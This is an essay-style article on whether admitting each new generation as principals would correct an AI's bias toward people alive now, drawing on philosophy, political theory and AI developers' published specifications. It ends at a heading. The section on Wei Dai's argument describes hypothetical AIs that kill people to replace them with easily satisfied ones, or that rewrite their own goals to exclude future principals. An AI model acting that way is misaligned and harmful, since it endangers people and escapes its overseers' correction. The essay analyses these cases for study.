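# Does admitting each new generation correct the bias of AI aligned with people alive today?

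## Whose wishes an aligned AI serves, and how later people come to count

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human intentions or values. One version is intent alignment, in which a system tries to do what its principals want it to do. A principal is a person or body whose wishes or instructions the system is designed to serve. In practice, principals are living people or organisations run by living people. But a capable system that acts for them may help determine how people born much later will live, how many there will be and who they will be. Such a system has a present-generation bias if it gives the interests of people who do not yet exist less weight than the interests of people alive now, or no weight.

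One reply to this worry is that the bias is temporary. Someone born in 2060 has no say over what an AI does in 2030, but from 2060 onwards the AI serves that person along with everyone else and can correct its earlier mistakes. This reply relies on an admission rule called rolling inclusion, under which each person becomes a principal, with equal weight, once they exist. Whether the rule would correct the bias depends on several assumptions, which are easier to see after considering whom AI systems serve today and which later people are affected.

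### Doing what someone wants

An AI can do exactly what someone asks without doing what they want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, begins with the simplest target, an AI that does exactly what its principal instructs, and recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Similarly, engineers trained an agent to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, and it kept going in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

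A better target is what Gabriel calls expressed intentions, where the agent does what the principal means. This is the closest of Gabriel's categories to intent alignment. The four other targets are the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's objective interests, and values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. The boundaries between these targets are not sharp, because an AI may need to understand preferences and values to follow an intention well, especially when the instruction mentions them. Gabriel gives the example of an agent told to "do what is best for everyone". An intent-aligned system could try sincerely to follow that instruction and still need to know whether "everyone" includes people born next century. The principal's intention may not settle this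 if the principal never thought about them.

Gabriel also points out that a principal can intend something irrational, misinformed or harmful, and concludes that there may be reasons to limit how far an AI acts on its principal's intentions, however well it can follow them. An AI can therefore be fully intent-aligned and still treat people who are not its principals badly.

The term "principal" comes from economics, where it means someone who delegates authority to an agent, as shareholders do to managers and citizens to elected representatives. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this model to AI and argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned in the abstract. The useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". On LaCroix's account, misalignment can come from a badly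 specified objective, from people's inability to check what the system does, or from the variety of people with a stake in it. That last source, the principals axis, is independent of the other two, so a system may work transparently and almost perfectly while pursuing one group's goals at another's expense.

LaCroix's possible principals include the users, designers and companies on whose behalf a system acts, and also the individuals it affects. Predictive policing shows why including affected people matters. Police forces may use a system that engineers built on biased arrest records, and the communities it affects most have the least access to correcting it. People who do not yet exist have no such access until they are born. Present-generation bias can therefore be seen as a case of LaCroix's question "for whom", in which date of birth decides who counts as a principal.

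### Whom current systems serve

AI developers have had to settle the matter for their own products, because a model that receives conflicting instructions needs some way to rank them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it intends them to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh and on whose behalf it should act. At the moment there are three types:

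- Anthropic itself, which trains Claude and bears final responsibility for it.
- Operators, the companies and individuals that reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, usually to build products.
- Users, who talk to Claude in the conversation.

A party's role in the conversation decides whether it is an operator or a user, and one developer working alone can be both. An AI can also fill these roles, as when one instance of Claude directs others as its subagents and acts as their operator or user. Claude trusts the three types to different degrees, roughly in the order listed, although users have some entitlements that operators cannot override.

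Anthropic distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people, whose interests Claude should consider but not represent. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. People who do not exist yet cannot give instructions or take part in a conversation, so they could only belong to the second group.

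OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* identifies the humans as users, developers and OpenAI itself. As an example of faithfulness, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use that person's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

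OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's summary of the company's announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one prevails. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with its predecessor and finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI, developers and users therefore occupy much the same positions as Anthropic, operators and users.

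OpenAI's rules do give other people some protection. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Later generations could in principle benefit from both. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because it would be substituting its own judgment for people's. That leaves future choices to the people alive then, but it gives them no standing today.

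Neither company's scheme makes anyone a principal by birth. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai, its own chat service, to be over 18, so under that rule a child born in 2026 could not use it before 2044, though Claude may well encounter minors elsewhere, including on platforms that other companies design for them. An adult who never uses either company's products is not a principal of their models. A firm can be one from the day it starts if it has an operator's account. Principals also differ widely in how much weight they get. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the outside reviewers of Claude's constitution, noted at a public event that Anthropic openly disclaims a constitution in the legal sense of one "flowing from the governed".

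Rolling inclusion is therefore a fairly ambitious proposal. It would have an AI count people because they exist, rather than because of their role, and give them all equal weight instead of different degrees of trust. It makes most sense for a system that acts for a whole population, such as one that plans a country's housing or energy supply, and little sense for a chat assistant helping one customer with a spreadsheet. Current documents do not rule out adopting it later, since Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

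### Which later people are at stake

The label "future people" is too coarse here, as a family's decision shows. Two parents live in a small flat with their four-year-old daughter, and the mother is seven months pregnant. They are thinking of moving to a house outside the city. They will have a third child if they move, but not if they stay.

The parents and their daughter are people alive now. The baby due in two months is a future person, someone who will exist whatever the parents decide about the house. (Anyone who thinks the baby already exists can substitute a child whom strangers on another continent will conceive next week.) The third child is a possible person, someone whose existence depends on whether the parents move. This difference between the baby and the third child remains however good the third child's life in the house would be.

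The philosopher Derek Parfit classified choices in a corresponding way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by asking who would ever live on each option.

A *same-people choice* is one that doesn't affect who will ever live. Deciding whether the daughter or the baby gets the larger bedroom is, for all practical purposes, such a choice.

In a *same-number choice*, the same number of people will ever live whichever option is chosen, but they will not all be the same people. Suppose the parents have decided to have a third child and are choosing only whether to conceive this year or in two years. One more child will be born either way, but it will be a different child because it will come from a different egg and sperm.

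In a *different-number choice*, more people will live if one option is chosen than if the other is. Whether to have a third child at all is a different-number choice, and for this family, so is whether to move.

Same-number and different-number choices are both existence decisions, which means they determine who will exist, how many people will exist, or both. Many public policies involve such decisions, although officials seldom describe them that way. A national programme that makes larger homes affordable would affect many thousands of couples as the house affects this one, and would also change when and with whom people conceive. An AI that plans such a programme for its principals is making existence decisions, even if nobody has asked it to think about future people.

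The family also shows how rolling inclusion would work. A household AI following this rule would give equal weight to each person in the home. Today the parents and their daughter each have one third of the weight. When the baby arrives, each of the four will have one quarter. If the family moves and the third child is born, each share will fall to one fifth. If the family stays, the shares will remain at one quarter. When the AI gives its advice about the house, the baby and the third child both have a weight of zero. A small child has wishes but cannot form a view on property, so a real version of the rule would need, in addition to equal weights, someone to speak for young children or a way of acting on their interests.

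### From present concern to later admission

People who are not principals when the AI decides may still count in other ways. An AI that serves people's interests, for example, needs a principle for deciding whose interests count, and Gabriel asks whether to include only people currently alive or also those not yet born.

A footnote to that question describes the most obvious way an AI serving the living might end up serving their successors. If present people care about future people, or have a stake in how they fare, then an AI aligned with present people's preferences or interests will give some weight to future people too. Many people, for example, want their grandchildren to inherit a habitable planet. Gabriel accepts that AI can come to serve future people this way but expects the effect to weaken for people further in the future. Few people who would give up a holiday for a grandchild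 would do the same for a descendant ten generations on. An intent-aligned AI's concern for later people would also depend on how earlier people feel about them, so its conduct would change if those feelings did.

For that reason, Gabriel would rather base concern for future people on the idea that they have value themselves and deserve consideration when powerful technologies are designed. The footnote cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location". An AI aligned with moral principles, rather than with intentions or preferences, could give weight directly to the claims of people not yet born. But someone has to choose those principles, and anyone who chooses them now belongs to the present generation. Gabriel treats the question of who has the right to choose them as one of the two main difficulties for alignment with values.

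Rolling inclusion gives people full weight only once they are present, so it does not rely on the sympathy of those alive earlier or on a moral principle that they build in beforehand. Concern that fades with distance would then matter less, because a person born in 2060 could make demands with as much standing as any other principal, even if nobody in 2030 had cared about them. The AI would still make decisions before the people who must live with them arrive, and those people are supposed to be able to correct afterwards what it neglected.

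### The argument in five premises

A newcomer is someone who becomes a principal after the AI has begun to act for earlier ones. With that term, the argument runs:

1. The AI will go on admitting newcomers with equal weight.
2. The decisions that matter to newcomers will still be open when they arrive.
3. Newcomers can object to whatever wronged them.
4. Newcomers' judgment is independent of the decision under review.
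5. Everyone whom the AI neglected eventually arrives.

Conclusion: the bias toward the present generation corrects itself.

The positive case comes first, in the section on how later people can correct what they inherit. The sections after it discuss the premises in order.

Premise 1 is about the AI and whoever controls it. It requires the rule to remain in force even though every admission reduces the share of the people already included, as the baby's birth reduced the daughter's share from a third to a quarter. The section on whether an AI serving present people would keep admitting new ones tests this premise.

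Under Premise 2, newcomers have something left to decide. An equal say over the use of a forest is worth more before the trees are cut down than after. The section on decisions already closed when later people arrive covers lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot change or would find prohibitively hard to change.

Premise 3 raises the question of whether newcomers can complain, as well as whether they have power. To correct a wrong done to them, newcomers need to be able to say that it wronged them, but they would never have been born without some of the decisions they might complain about. The section on whether people can object to the decision that brought them into existence covers this difficulty, which philosophers call the nonidentity problem.

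Premise 4 concerns how well a newcomer's judgment works as a check. If the third child grows up in the house and approves of the move, the approval comes from someone who exists because of the move and whose tastes the house helped form. A separate section discusses whether newcomers judge independently of those who created them.

Under premise 5, admitting newcomers corrects the AI's bias only for people who become newcomers. Two sections relevant to this premise cover how many people an AI would create if only existing people counted, and whether people who are never created have been neglected at all. The second question depends partly on person-affecting views, according to which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

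## The case that later people can correct what they inherit

Democracies already have something close to rolling inclusion. Each year more young people reach voting age and can then help change laws that earlier voters passed. Political thinkers have long debated whether this makes up for having had no say when those laws were passed, and much of that debate also applies to an AI that serves a whole population.

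### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from a principle he thought self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. If a man could leave debts on his land after his death, he argued, he could consume several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs often pay an ancestor's debts, but only because the law of their society requires it, and no such law applies between whole generations.

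To turn this principle into a number of years, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so for them he set the limit at the moment when a majority of those who were adults at the time of the decision have died.

Jefferson calculated how long it takes for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. He used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and supposed that 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. Such a society always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year. Half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded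 that no nation can validly extend a debt beyond that term and that every law and constitution expires at the end of it.

The figure is also the time newcomers take to become half of the electorate, because the number of adults in this society is constant. Rolling inclusion counts people from birth, so the relevant figure is the one Jefferson's table gives for people of all ages, 24 years and 8 months. Longer lives lengthen this period. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and the population stayed constant, newcomers would need 40 years to match the weight of the people who were there before them.

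In Jefferson's best hypothetical example, Louis XV and his contemporaries borrow from lenders in Genoa and spend the money on food and drink. They agree to pay no interest for 19 years and 12.5% a year forever after. Jefferson denied that the French of 1789 would owe anything. The example shows present-generation bias in a very pure form, since the people who decide get the whole benefit and most of them are dead when payments begin.

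Jefferson wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to automatic expiry. He argued that the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery and private interests corrupt them. Every such obstacle to legislation favours whoever benefits from a permanent law, because its opponents must win support to end it. If the law expired automatically, its beneficiaries would have to win support to renew it. Rolling inclusion, as stated so far, gives newcomers only the equivalent of repeal. On Jefferson's reasoning, an AI's long-running plans should lapse unless the people then alive renew them.

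### Which of Madison's objections survive

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea "a great one" but doubted that it fitted the course of human affairs, and he raised separate difficulties with applying it to constitutions, to commitments that a legislature cannot revoke and to ordinary laws.

Madison's objection about debts is the strongest. The living have a natural right only to the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit improvements that dead people made, and whoever benefits from those improvements owes something for them. A nation may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have harmed many generations, and Madison thought that Americans had perhaps taken on their own national debt mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such loans. He proposed instead that the living should owe no more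 than the dead had advanced to them.

This objection holds, and it helps separate justified burdens from unjustified ones. Jefferson's Genoese loan fails the test because the borrowers consumed the money and left later people only the debt. An AI that commits a city to forty years of payments for flood defences has not neglected someone born in the twentieth year, provided the defences still protect that person and are worth the payments. Newcomers therefore can't object to a cost merely because they inherited it. Madison added, however, that few inherited national burdens would pass his test.

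Madison also feared instability. A constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and might leave the country without a government for a time. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. He accepted that expiry protects better against oppression than repeal does, because repeal requires new legislation, which can be blocked. But the same obstacles could stop a legislature from renewing a good law in time, and so risk anarchy.

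That reply is convincing against the proposal that everything should expire, but less so against expiry dates for selected decisions. Madison accepted that the principle could be useful in particular cases. For example, an AI could keep land titles in force indefinitely but let its plan for dividing a region's water lapse every twenty years unless the people then alive renewed it.

Madison's remaining argument is that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not positively dissent. Without this doctrine, he argued, even majority votes would not bind newcomers, who would have to agree expressly to majority rule or pass every law again unanimously. This may explain why newcomers have to obey the laws they inherit, but it does little to show that they have corrected them. Silence is good evidence of agreement only where people can easily object, and Jefferson had just listed the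 reasons why they often cannot. Madison conceded that the doctrine could be dangerous and hoped that well-designed government would contain the danger. An AI that treated silence as approval would count young children as supporting its existing plans, even though they are too young to object.

### Whether today's decisions bind the unborn

If people can repeal what they inherit, perhaps they were not wronged by having no vote on it. The political scientist Ludvig Beckman defended a view like this in 2009. According to *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), he argued that present governments cannot rule future people, because future people can repeal or modify the laws.

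The point matters for the principle in democratic theory that everyone bound by a decision, subject to it or coerced by it should have a say in it. If a law from 2030 is still in force in 2060 only because the people of 2060 have left it in place, then on Beckman's view they are ruling themselves, and the legislators of 2030 did not need to consult them.

Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. A factory that pollutes a river burdens the village downstream but does not govern it. For Beckman, governing depends on de facto authority, which means roughly that people actually treat someone's directives as binding, and he thinks such authority is unlikely ever to hold between generations. That is plausible for human legislation, because dead legislators cannot issue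 orders and their statutes take effect only through living judges and officials.

Schmidt and Barrett also describe an opposing argument by the philosopher Tyler John. A government owes its subjects a justification because of some relation it has to them, such as coercion or domination, and John argues that whichever relation creates this demand among contemporaries also holds between generations. Domination is the clearest case. On the republican theory of freedom, one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even without using it. Living people have such power over those who come later, while remote future people cannot affect the lives of the living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* calls this asymmetry permanent, unlike power among contemporaries, which can shift.

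Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a rule and its results. If a law passed in 2030 lets farmers drain an aquifer, newcomers can repeal it in 2060, but repeal will not refill the aquifer. Beckman can consistently say that the farmers burdened the newcomers without governing them. His argument is about democratic legitimacy, and *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman, 2023) similarly challenges the claim that legitimacy requires including future generations in today's decisions. But whether an AI's bias corrects itself depends on the burden, which newcomers still bear even if nobody governed them.

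AI also weakens Beckman's point about authority. A system that received its instructions in 2030 could still be carrying them out in 2060 without any living official's cooperation. Newcomers would then need a working way to change the instructions, because ceasing to enforce them would have no effect.

### Why democracies still favour the present

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) accepts that later citizens may try to change the laws they inherit but warns that this "may be difficult or futile". By then critical resources may be gone, and the political institutions people need to cope with the damage may have decayed. Thompson calls a bias in the laws that favours present over future generations "presentism", and he finds four sources of it in democracies. Admitting newcomers affects each source differently.

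People tend to prefer what is near to what is distant, and responsive governments write that preference into law. New generations share this preference, so admitting them does not remove it, though they may bring other opinions.

Supporters of democracy have also long held that the people a law affects are the best judges of it. This belief leads representatives to attend to those who can already report how a law affects them. Admitting each new generation helps a great deal here, because once newcomers exist, they can describe their own situation and nobody has to guess what they would have wanted.

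Elected officials hold power for limited terms and want results before they leave. An AI with no term of office might avoid this pressure, unless the people instructing it face an election.

Finally, older voters are numerous, and public policy favors them. Thompson's example is Social Security, the American pension system, which taxes younger people to support the old at a level the young cannot expect to receive themselves. Newcomers to an AI's group of principals would also begin as a small minority and, judging by the figure above, might remain one for about forty years.

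People commonly favour the near future. Those born in 2060 can correct what the generation of 2030 did to them, but they have no more reason than their predecessors to protect people born in 2090. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mentions a related pattern that Stephen Gardiner calls the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation pursues modest benefits for itself and together they do severe harm to everyone who follows. Under rolling inclusion, each generation could repair part of what it inherited and still pass on new damage.

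Defenders can cite *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025), which reports that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, fiscal sustainability and early childhood education. Democracy scores also correlate strongly with an index of solidarity between generations. This correlation does not show that handing power to newcomers causes the better treatment, and doing better than an autocracy is a much lower standard than giving later people equal weight. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that rule by the living must be especially bad for their successors.

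### Concern passed from parent to child

Later correction may not be the only protection future people have. People care about their children, who will care about theirs, so perhaps somebody is always looking after the next generation and nobody needs to care about strangers several centuries away. Thompson discusses a similar argument, which starts from the fact that a citizenry changes gradually and its members have ties to those who follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers, including Samuel Scheffler, also defend forms of reciprocity in which the first contributors need not be among those who finally benefit.

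Thompson answers that these ties weaken with distance, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more later. Gabriel raises the same doubt in a footnote on AI and future people.

Suppose an AI adds up its principals' wishes, and each parent gives each child a fraction *a* of the weight they give themselves. Suppose also that people care about their grandchildren only through their children. A child has two parents, so they receive a total weight of 2*a*. A grandchild has four grandparents who each give them *a*², for a total of 4*a*². A descendant *n* generations later receives (2*a*)ⁿ, where 100% is the weight a living person gives themselves.

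| Weight each parent gives a child | Children | Third generation | Fifth generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.35 | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The top row shows the chain of concern at its best. Each ancestor cares less about remote descendants, but remote descendants have more ancestors, and the two effects cancel out exactly. If parents care even a little less than this, the total concern shrinks with every generation. For example, if a store of toxic waste will leak in the fifth generation, about 150 years from now, and do 100 units of harm, an AI using the weights in the bottom row would count that harm as about 3 units, so it would refuse to spend 4 units today to prevent it.

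Nobody knows the value of *a*, but spending gives a rough idea of what people care about. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicts that people will use aligned AIs mostly to increase their own consumption. He cites American household spending in 2019, when most of the money went on things such as housing, utilities and vehicles, and only 3.1% went to charity and voluntary gifts. People are many times richer than their ancestors but still spend mainly on themselves, their families and their friends, so Barnett sees little reason to think wealth from AI will change the pattern.

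Barnett's figures are stronger evidence against concern for strangers than against the chain. When parents pay for a larger flat so that their children have room, the rent counts as household consumption, but it is also the first link of the chain. Household budgets cannot separate parents' own consumption from care for their children, and Barnett says himself that the breakdown is not a full measure of altruism. The 3.1% does suggest that once descendants are remote enough to be strangers, people will not do much to make up for the concern lost over the generations in between.

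Rolling inclusion improves on the chain because it recalculates the weights with each new generation. In the bottom row, the fifth generation has a weight of 3% today, 6% when today's children decide, 50% in its own parents' time, and 100% once its members exist. The AI would therefore eventually aim to repair the waste store, but by then repair might no longer be possible at a reasonable price.

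### Preparing for people who will share power

People who expect to share power with newcomers may begin to consider them before they arrive. Jefferson saw this advantage in his proposal. If the constitution declared that debts lapse after 19 years, lenders and borrowers would both be more cautious, and nations would borrow less and find it harder to pay for wars. Lenders would be acting to protect their own money, but their caution would also protect the unborn.

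Thompson hopes for a similar effect from what he calls posterity impact statements. Governments would have to justify any harm their actions might do to future citizens' ability to govern themselves, and defend the statement before an independent authority. He expects officials to make better decisions if they know they will have to do this. His model is the environmental impact assessment, which he says is effective if properly administered. But the officials would answer to people alive at the same time. Future citizens cannot hold their representatives to account themselves, because those representatives will be gone by the time some of these citizens exist.

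Anticipation can also work against newcomers, because people may be tempted to make decisions permanent before the newcomers arrive, especially when that is easy to do. The parents in the small flat know that in two months the baby will have a quarter of the weight in their household AI. That gives them a reason not to rent a one-bedroom flat that the AI will soon advise them to leave. But if they badly want the one-bedroom flat, it also gives them a reason to sign a ten-year lease now, while the baby's weight is still zero.

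Madison also noticed that if people expect their arrangements to lapse, property loses value as the date approaches and steady work becomes less attractive. People then forgo some investments, such as planting an orchard or repairing a harbour, that would have benefited the newcomers the expiry date was supposed to protect.

### When the case succeeds

The argument works as its defenders intend in the example of the family's bedrooms. Suppose the household AI gives the large room to the daughter because only she can ask for it. The baby will exist whoever gets the room, and the children can swap later. When the baby is old enough to want the large room, the AI will give that wish as much weight as the daughter's. The baby can't get back the few years spent in a small room because of the early bias, but the unfairness doesn't have to continue.

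The result depends on all three facts. If the parents had rented the second bedroom to a lodger on a twenty-year contract, the baby's request would probably come too late. If they had told the AI that the daughter's wishes always come first, the baby would grow up in the home without gaining an equal say in it. And if the family decided to stay, the third child would never be born and so could not object later.

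Present people have most control over whether power is really handed over. Thompson suggests that citizens should leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as they have. This standard requires little knowledge of who later people will be or what they will want. For an AI, it would mean that the principals of 2060 could change its instructions at least as easily as the principals of 2030 could. The earlier principals would have to leave that power intact even when they expected newcomers to use it against their plans.

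## Whether an AI serving present people would go on admitting new ones

Rolling inclusion works only if the AI keeps admitting new people, even though on any given day it serves only the people who exist that day. The parents in the small flat accept the baby's quarter share because they love the baby. An AI that adds up its principals' wishes has no reason to admit a newcomer unless some of those wishes give it one, and a capable AI may be able to change the rule it uses to add them up.

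### Wei Dai's three sums

Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, described this difficulty on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post concerns preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. It compares three goals that programmers might give a superintelligent AI. Each goal ranks world-histories, or complete courses of events, by adding up how good they are according to certain people:

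- *U* counts everyone who ever exists in the world-history.
- *U′* counts everyone who exists at the time of the decision.
- *U″* counts everyone who existed at one fixed time, *T*₀.

*U* lets the AI choose whom it has to please, although it may look the fairest because it counts future people from the start. Suppose ten people are alive and the AI has 100 units of resources. Each fully satisfied person adds 1 to the total, and each of these ten needs 10 units, so the AI can reach a total of 10 by serving them. It could instead create 100 people who want only a lamp that stays lit, using one unit for each person and their lamp, and reach a total of 100. Even if the AI lets the original ten die and each death subtracts 5, the total is still 50. Wei Dai feared that such an AI might kill everyone and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade people to be happier with the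 universe as it is.

*U′* removes the reward for creating lamp-lovers, because they don't exist when the AI decides. If the AI applies *U′* afresh at every decision, it is following rolling inclusion. But its standard then changes whenever someone is born or dies, which makes it time-inconsistent: by its later standard it will reject plans that it chose by its earlier one. For an AI that starts work in 2030, the argument continues like this:

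1. In 2030 the AI judges the whole future, including 2060 and everything after it, by the wishes of the people alive in 2030.
2. It predicts that in 2060 it will judge by the wishes of the people alive then, and will make some choices that the people of 2030 would dislike.
3. By its 2030 standard, the future would go better if that standard never changed.
4. If it can modify itself, it therefore replaces *U′* with *U″* and sets *T*₀ to 2030.

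After that, the AI has no further reason to change its goal, and nobody born later becomes a principal. Wei Dai doubted that utilitarians would want the people alive at one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future.

People often have good reason to guard against their own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who plans to save for retirement but, each time a payment comes near, prefers to spend the money on one more small treat. Most people would approve if this saver had the bank take the money automatically. The AI that rewrites itself does something similar, but its later standard differs from its earlier one because more people have joined, who may have a good claim to be heard.

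The argument works only if newcomers want different things than present people do, since otherwise the AI gains nothing by excluding them. The AI must also be able to bind its later self, though it may not need access to its own code to do so, because it could build a successor with the goal *U″* or commit resources in advance.

Mitchell Porter replied in a comment on the post that only a badly programmed AI would make the switch. *U′* varies with time and *U″* does not, so they are different functions, and the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. A programmer could resolve this ambiguity either way. An AI that judges every future year by the people alive now has the motive that Wei Dai described. An AI that judges each year by the people alive in that year already aims to satisfy the people of 2060, so it gains nothing by refusing to admit new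 people. But it also has the defect of *U*, because it can make its work easier by filling 2060 with people who are easy to satisfy.

### Counting everyone who could exist

If the trouble is that the AI's list depends on who exists, a programmer might put everyone on it. Wei Dai mentioned an approach by the economist Robin Hanson that takes account of past people, future people and people who could exist but never will, and asked how the AI should weigh all their wishes. A commenter, RobinZ, pointed out that with equal weights the wishes would add up to zero whatever the AI did. For every possible person who wants a forest preserved, another wants it felled just as strongly, and the same holds for every other wish.

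Hanson answered that this prevents the sum from settling the choice but doesn't make it wrong. To break the tie, he would prefer to create creatures that existing creatures would like to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences. Newcomers' preferences would count once someone had chosen to create them, but existing creatures would decide which possible people to create.

Hanson presented the proposal as part of a view he called "dealism", on which morality resembles a deal whose scope can be narrow or wide. He warned that anyone who leaves out possible creatures may go on to leave out future ones, then animals, then people with low IQ, until only the programmers and their friends remain. When Wei Dai asked what animals could offer in return, Hanson replied that creatures get weight both because they have something to offer and because others who have something to offer care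 about them. People who do not exist yet can offer nothing, so their weight comes entirely from other people's concern. Another commenter, denisbider, added that once a powerful AI does everything, nobody else will have anything to offer either. If denisbider is right, newcomers would lose the bargaining power that young people today can expect to have as workers and taxpayers.

### People who would accept a closed list

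Some commenters on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* saw nothing wrong with *U″*. One, wedrifid, pointed out that many people alive now have altruistic preferences that could take future people into account, and thought *U″* was at least coherent enough to implement without catastrophic or absurd results. Another, jimmy, wanted an AI to serve jimmy's own wishes, which include some concern for others, and regarded giving other people any further weight as cooperation. On this view, the AI's designers should include people they can easily trade with, and people alive at the same time are the easiest.

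A third, Kutta, argued that current people's wishes already include everything that deserves consideration, since people care deeply about their future selves and about future people. Anything added from outside, in Kutta's view, would be as arbitrary as the wishes of a randomly chosen machine. This position is consistent, and it shows that Wei Dai's argument refutes rolling inclusion only as a prediction of what an AI would do. Someone who thinks newcomers have a claim of their own can still object to *U″*, although an AI that follows *U′* in 2030 gives that claim no weight.

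Present people also have a selfish reason to hesitate. LauraABJ observed that a person's preferences change with their surroundings and brain chemistry, and that an AI which fixed its goal by the humans living today would leave no room for growth and change. If the household AI of the four-year-old daughter in the small flat adopts *U″* this evening and reads the rule as covering wishes people have at *T*₀, it will still be serving the wishes she had at four when she is forty. Her parents could ask for a rule that follows each listed person's wishes as they change. That rule would protect her but still exclude the baby, so this concern gives the family a reason to keep the AI's goal flexible, but not to keep its list open.

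### A grant instead of a voice

How much newcomers lose depends on how much present people care about them. Suppose a country will spend 100 units of public money in 2060. The people alive today want to spend all of it on restoring old town centres. By 2060, newcomers will make up three quarters of the population, and they will want to build new towns.

Under rolling inclusion everyone controls an equal share, so 25 units go to X and 75 to Y. An AI that judges only by what today's people want will permanently assign all 100 units to X while it still can.

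Suppose each group's benefit is the square root of the units spent on what it wants, so the first units help most. Suppose also that today's people give the newcomers' benefit half the weight of their own. If *x* units go to X, the AI maximises √*x* + 0.5√(100 − *x*). This total is highest when the last unit spent on each side adds the same amount to it, which happens when the newcomers get a quarter as much as present people. The AI therefore fixes the split at 80 to 20.

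| Split (X to Y) | Total if present people don't care about newcomers | Total if they give newcomers' benefit a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 to 20 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 25 to 75 | 5.0 | 9.3 |

Because present people care about newcomers, the AI grants newcomers 20 units, but newcomers cannot raise that amount by arguing for more in 2060. Even these moderately generous people would rather give newcomers nothing, which they value at 10.0, than let them have an equal say, which they value at 9.3. The AI would choose to give present people 25 units and newcomers 75 only if present people gave the newcomers' benefit about 1.7 times the weight of their own.

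The result changes somewhat if the AI is unsure what newcomers will want. Suppose it knows they will want either Y or a third project, Z, and considers the two equally likely. If it has to assign every unit now, it does best with about 89 units for X and between 5 and 6 each for Y and Z, and the expected total falls to 10.6. If it reserves 20 units and lets the newcomers choose between Y and Z when they arrive, the total is 11.2 again. Present people's standard therefore gives the AI a reason to leave that choice to the newcomers.

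That reason applies only to how the 20 units are used. An equal say over the whole budget still scores 9.3. If the AI were also unsure how badly newcomers would need the money, it would have a reason to wait before setting the size of the grant, but it could then ask newcomers about their needs and still decide by the old weights. Similarly, a parent can learn what to buy by asking a child what she wants for her birthday, without giving her control of the household budget.

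Present people might, however, care about the rule itself as well as its results. If they value newcomers having an equal say at more than about 1.9, the gap between 9.3 and 11.2, the AI will keep the list open because they want it open. So premise 1 can be true of an AI that serves only present people, provided enough of them hold this wish strongly and still hold it when meeting newcomers' demands means giving up much more.

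### Fear of worse values

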